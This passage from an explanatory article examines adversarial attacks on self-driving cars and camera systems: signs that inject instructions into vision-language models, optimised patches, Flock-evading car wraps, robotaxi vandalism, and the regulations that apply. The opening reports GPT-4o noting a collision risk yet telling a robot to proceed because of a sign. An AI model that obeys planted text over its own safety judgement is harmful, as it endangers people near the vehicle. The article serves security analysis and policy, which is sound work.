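In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the robot might collide with something if it moved forward, but still told it to proceed because of the sign. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so on the road photographs the signs raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it is better at reading text. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable, unless it is also better at judging which instructions to follow. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither model was trained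 specifically for driving, so the rates may be quite different for a current driving model.

In the CVPR winners' own tests, random strings of characters on the pictures did more damage than meaningful words.

A car can't ignore writing, because it has to obey road signs and workers who hold up temporary ones. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should instead check whether an instruction fits the situation. Chatbots that read untrusted documents face the same problem. A separate emergency brake would also help, since it could stop the car whatever the model had read.

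### From simulators and toy cars to commercial vehicles

Simulators let researchers crash a car repeatedly and switch off one part of its software at a time, which is how Wong and colleagues found what was blocking their attacks. Simulators are less reliable for predicting whether a printed pattern will work on a street. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that weaknesses found in simulators carry over to physical systems. But Wong and colleagues' stopping attack on TCP failed when they designed the patch without allowing for the simulator's lighting and colours. Even in the successful tests, they had switched off realistic lighting on the patch, and real sunlight varies much more than the lighting in those tests.

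Tests on toy cars use real cameras and real light, but the cars travel slowly over short distances, usually with one camera. The driving models in these tests also differ from commercial ones. Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses TCP, NEAT or Rails. A company's model may have been trained on far more driving and have more rules constraining it.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* tested driving models with a full-size Audi Q8. Without an attack, the models predicted the car's path to within 8 centimetres on average. Under attack, the end of the predicted path was off by up to about 8 metres. But the attack changed the numbers that described the car's surroundings instead of anything in front of its cameras. The predictions also never reached the controls, which made the test safe but meant it couldn't show whether errors would build up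 as the car moved.

None of these experiments compares a chain of modules with an end-to-end model under the same conditions. To do that, researchers would need to run both kinds of driving program in the same car, with the same sensors and training drives. Attackers with full knowledge of each program would get equal time to design full-size signs, posters and screens to fool it. The car would drive past them on a closed track at ordinary speeds, with and without separate safety rules and emergency braking. The researchers would count how often it left its lane, failed to stop or stopped for no reason. They would need about 200 runs with each program to reliably tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%. If the programs' failure rates differed only when the separate safety systems were off, those systems would matter more to a car's security than whether its model was trained as a whole.

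## Would anyone attack a car this way, and what must its maker show?

All the attackers so far have been researchers who wanted to learn something or warn a manufacturer. Someone who wanted to hurt people or block a street could choose from many methods, most of which need no machine learning.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses researchers' favourite example, the stop sign, to argue that attackers have easier options than subtly altering what a model sees. A saboteur who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could design a subtle sticker for the sign, but this takes expertise, and the sticker may not work on the cars that pass. The saboteur could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every model, in any light and from any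 angle. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped invent the fast gradient sign method four years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

They also looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody can see, and found none. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers will put up with a worse picture.

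An attacker could remove a stop sign, but carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A car that handles a missing sign safely should also be safe when its model fails to detect a sign. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted that a model should be made to resist tiny changes to signs if it would then misread unaltered signs more often.

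The argument is weaker for lane markings. In simulated tests by Sato and colleagues, short false lane lines hardly ever pushed OpenPilot out of its lane, while an optimised patch of the same length usually did. An attacker who wants a car to swerve may therefore do better with an optimised patch than with painted lines.

### How attackers treat other systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

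They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

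The phishing data includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good gradient attack would make the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, so the experts would never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their 2023 conference talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Attackers can also test cars more easily than these systems. Anyone can buy or rent a car, show it a hundred altered signs in private and watch the dashboard. Facebook's spam filter has several layers and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell what went wrong. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that detects network intrusions, which outsiders aren't meant to query.

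Ivan Evtimov and Tadayoshi Kohno, who both worked on the best-known stickers, used on stop signs in 2017, later joined a team that had full access to machine-learning products with millions of users. Their paper, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), also reports that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Many of the weaknesses the team found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

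They also found that even an attacker who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. That would work for an online service, but a carmaker can hardly lock out an attacker who owns the car they are practising on.

### Breaking into the software instead

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares attacks on machine learning with code-breaking. Mathematicians have found clever ways to break ciphers, but most real attackers exploit flaws in the surrounding software instead. He expects the same for machine learning. Someone who hacked into a sign-reading system could swap the labels "stop" and "45 mph", and adversarial training would not prevent this.

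Tencent Keen Security Lab, for example, misled Tesla's Autopilot with stickers, but it also found a software flaw that let the team steer the car with a gamepad. The gamepad gave the researchers direct control, whereas the stickers could move a car only at one spot on one road.

Schneier also sees two advantages in attacking the model. It is safer for the attacker, who uses the system as its makers intended and never breaks into a computer. It may also reach more targets, because hackers usually have to break into computers one at a time. The second advantage is doubtful for cars, because a sticker affects only the cars that drive past it, while a flaw in a maker's update system could expose a whole fleet at once.

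### What a subtle attack could offer

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety may help an attacker, because a change that people overlook lasts longer and is easier to deny. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) noted that the stop-sign stickers could pass for random graffiti.

To see how much the extra time matters, suppose 2,000 cars a day pass a junction (all the numbers here are invented). If someone puts a bag over the stop sign and a road crew removes the bag after half a day, 1,000 cars pass the covered sign. If nobody notices a sticker for 30 days, 60,000 cars pass it. But if only 1% of those cars are the model the sticker was designed for, and it works on one approach in ten, it fools 60 cars.

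So the bag still affects more cars than the sticker, including all those with human drivers, but everyone can see what caused a crash. With the sticker, human drivers stop as usual and only one company's cars run the sign, so a crash would look like the car's fault. That could suit a blackmailer or someone who wanted to ruin a particular maker's reputation.

A sticker would leave evidence, since the car's cameras may have recorded it and police could find it on the sign. A projected picture or an ultraviolet lamp leaves nothing at the scene. Investigators would look for an attack in the car's recordings only if they already suspected one.

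Not every attacker needs expertise. Once an expert has designed and published a pattern, anyone with a printer can use it. Most people who use a hacking tool didn't write it, and this is the best reply to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. AI agents that break published defences on their own also make the expert less necessary.

### What has happened on real roads

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a crash or a crime on the road to an adversarial pattern. The known cases are demonstrations. The AI Incident Database has an entry for Tencent's lane stickers, *Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, but its editors downgraded it from an incident to an "issue" because it doesn't meet their current criteria.

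OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes the nearest thing to an attack by a member of the public. Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got driverless Waymo taxis to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it rather than a special pattern. The OECD classes this as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but had not done so. Six years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had listed such shirts among the things a self-driving car must handle.

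People who want to stop robotaxis use even simpler methods. In Denver, a man has egged Waymo's cars about 30 times since the company started its service there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi, puts traffic cones around the robotaxi to keep it in place, and throws eggs at it. Waymo puts the total cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 each time.

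The car recognises the cones correctly and obeys them, so they are not adversarial examples, and better training against attacks would make no difference. Waymo could make its cars less likely to obey cones, but they would then be more likely to drive into roadworks, which they already do sometimes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

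The man's motive is unclear, but his car is registered to a company that provides cars to drivers for Lyft, a rival taxi service, so he may resent the competition. He makes no attempt to be subtle, and so far he hasn't needed to. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, though it was collecting evidence of possible damage. Stumpf wrote in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* on 3 December that it was still unclear whether police could charge him. Other people have slashed robotaxis' tyres or set them on fire. In July, Los Angeles police arrested a man over an attack on a Waymo that a bystander had filmed, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

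### A Toyota designed to fool a camera

Some people outside universities do make adversarial patterns, but they use them against surveillance. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour and other details. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera.

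Swearingen's software had improved its patterns by trial and error for a year, in about 31 million tests. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the software had beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He said of the Flock camera that "we proved it was effective", but Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out that he had tested against the camera only once and that the video wasn't out yet.

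Details that followed in September made the success look much smaller. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the software saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered all the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

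It isn't certain that the pattern is what worked. A car without visible windows looks less like a car, so a plain wrap over everything might have worked as well, but Carscoops mentions no such comparison. The wrap also defeated 11 open-source detectors but failed against a commercial camera, which is consistent with the tests on production cars, where patterns that worked on research models mostly failed.

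Swearingen says he is motivated by privacy and wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked". *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a shirt by Simon Weckert with a similar purpose. People with this motive put the pattern on their own property, benefit each time they pass a camera, and don't mind if other people stare. A saboteur at a junction has none of these reasons to prefer a pattern to a bag.

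Even most people who want to avoid cameras seem to choose cheaper methods. News4JAX (2025) reports that Florida police complain of drivers who tint, cover or alter their plates to dodge tolls and red-light cameras. The musician Benn Jordan demonstrated a subtler option, a clear sticker with small dots that is meant to confuse plate-reading software while leaving the plate readable to people. The sticker may be illegal under the Florida Legislature's *HB 253* (2025), which makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly attach material that interferes with the "detectability" of a plate's features, and a felony to use a plate-obscuring device to help commit a crime.

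A pattern made for privacy could also cause an accident. If a wrapped car is hard for detectors to recognise, a driver-assistance system that relies on a camera might fail to detect it on the road ahead. Nobody appears to have tested this. A maker that plans only for people who want to cause a crash would overlook this risk.

### What the rules require

A carmaker's legal duties depend mainly on where it sells its cars. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries. To get a new type of car approved there, a maker needs a certificate for its company-wide system for managing cyber risks. It must also assess the risks to that type of car, protect the car against them and test whether the protection works. The approval authority then checks some of these measures on a real vehicle.

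An annex to the regulation lists threats that the maker has to consider, including forged satellite-positioning messages and a magnet used to mislead a sensor in the gearbox, but not altered road signs. A sticker on a sign may not count as a cyber threat, because the regulation is about threats to electrical and electronic components, and a sticker leaves every component working as designed. The duty to protect and test applies if the maker's own assessment identifies altered signs as a serious risk, but not if the maker can justify rating the risk as negligible.

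Most makers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, for the assessment. They rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. One way to rate feasibility is to consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. This is close to the cost-based approach Apruzzese and colleagues recommend.

The rating can change as soon as someone publishes an attack. McAfee's researchers needed expertise and test cars to discover that a strip of tape on a speed limit sign could make a car misread it. Once they had published the result, anyone could copy the attack for almost nothing. The standard therefore also requires makers to keep watching for new weaknesses after a car goes on sale.

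ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A maker that follows it must argue, with evidence, that an AI component is safe enough for the conditions it will meet. The standard deals mainly with errors that arise without an attacker. It sets no minimum robust accuracy, and the maker chooses tests to suit the component.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws and standards with an explicit legal duty to address adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Act requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI. Until the Commission does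 so, Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly.

In the United States, makers certify their own cars and don't need federal approval before selling a new model. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls adversarial examples "evasion attacks", sorts them by what the attacker knows and can do, and discusses the limits of known defences. It gives makers and regulators a common vocabulary but sets no requirements for them.

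| Document | Binding on carmakers? | What it requires for adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Protection and tests, if the maker's assessment identifies the risk |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No, but many use it to comply with Regulation 155 | A risk process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | A safety argument, with tests chosen by the maker |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly | Countermeasures "where appropriate" |
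| NIST taxonomy | No | Nothing |

None of the five sets a standard attack that every car must withstand. A maker could comply with all of them without driving a car towards an altered sign, if it had good grounds for rating the risk as low.

### Worst case or plausible attacker

Whether that is good enough depends on which attacker a maker should have to plan for. It could be the strongest attacker anyone can devise within stated limits, as in the research on robust accuracy, or one the maker might plausibly face. Apruzzese and colleagues favour planning for plausible attackers, and see value even in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

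The main argument for planning around plausible attackers is that preparing for the worst case can get in the way of fixing more common problems. Waymo's cars drove into construction sites without being attacked, and engineers working on worst-case patterns have less time to fix how cars handle roadworks. Robust training can also make a model worse at reading ordinary signs, which cars encounter every day.

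Those who prefer the worst case answer that the number of past attacks, unlike a record of past weather, is a poor guide to what comes next. A single published pattern can make a new attack plausible while the cars it works on stay in use for another ten years. A maker that waits for the first crash will be redesigning its software while the vulnerable cars are already on the road.

The public record is too thin to settle whether anyone would attack a car this way. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add 4 million a week. Nobody outside the company can check whether any of those cars has been successfully attacked. Even if none has, the true rate could still be as high as one successful attack per 90 million miles, at 95% confidence, or about one every five months at the current mileage.

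When a car misses a sign or brakes for no reason, its maker could take the recorded frames, digitally remove any sticker or poster, and run the model again. If the error disappeared, the object probably caused it, whether or not anyone had meant it to. Regulation 155 already requires makers to report the attacks they detect to the authorities at least once a year, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Publishing even the yearly totals, along with the number of unexplained errors makers had checked this way, would show whether real attacks are rare or just unrecognised.

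Makers could also test how much time and money an attack takes. They would give an independent team a production car, a fixed budget and no inside information, and ask it to make a pattern that changes how the car drives in at least nine approaches out of ten. If a few people could do it in a week, the worst case would be plausible, and approving a car without such a test would be hard to defend. If a well-funded team failed after a year, the maker would have a good reason to work on other risks first, at least until attackers' tools improved.
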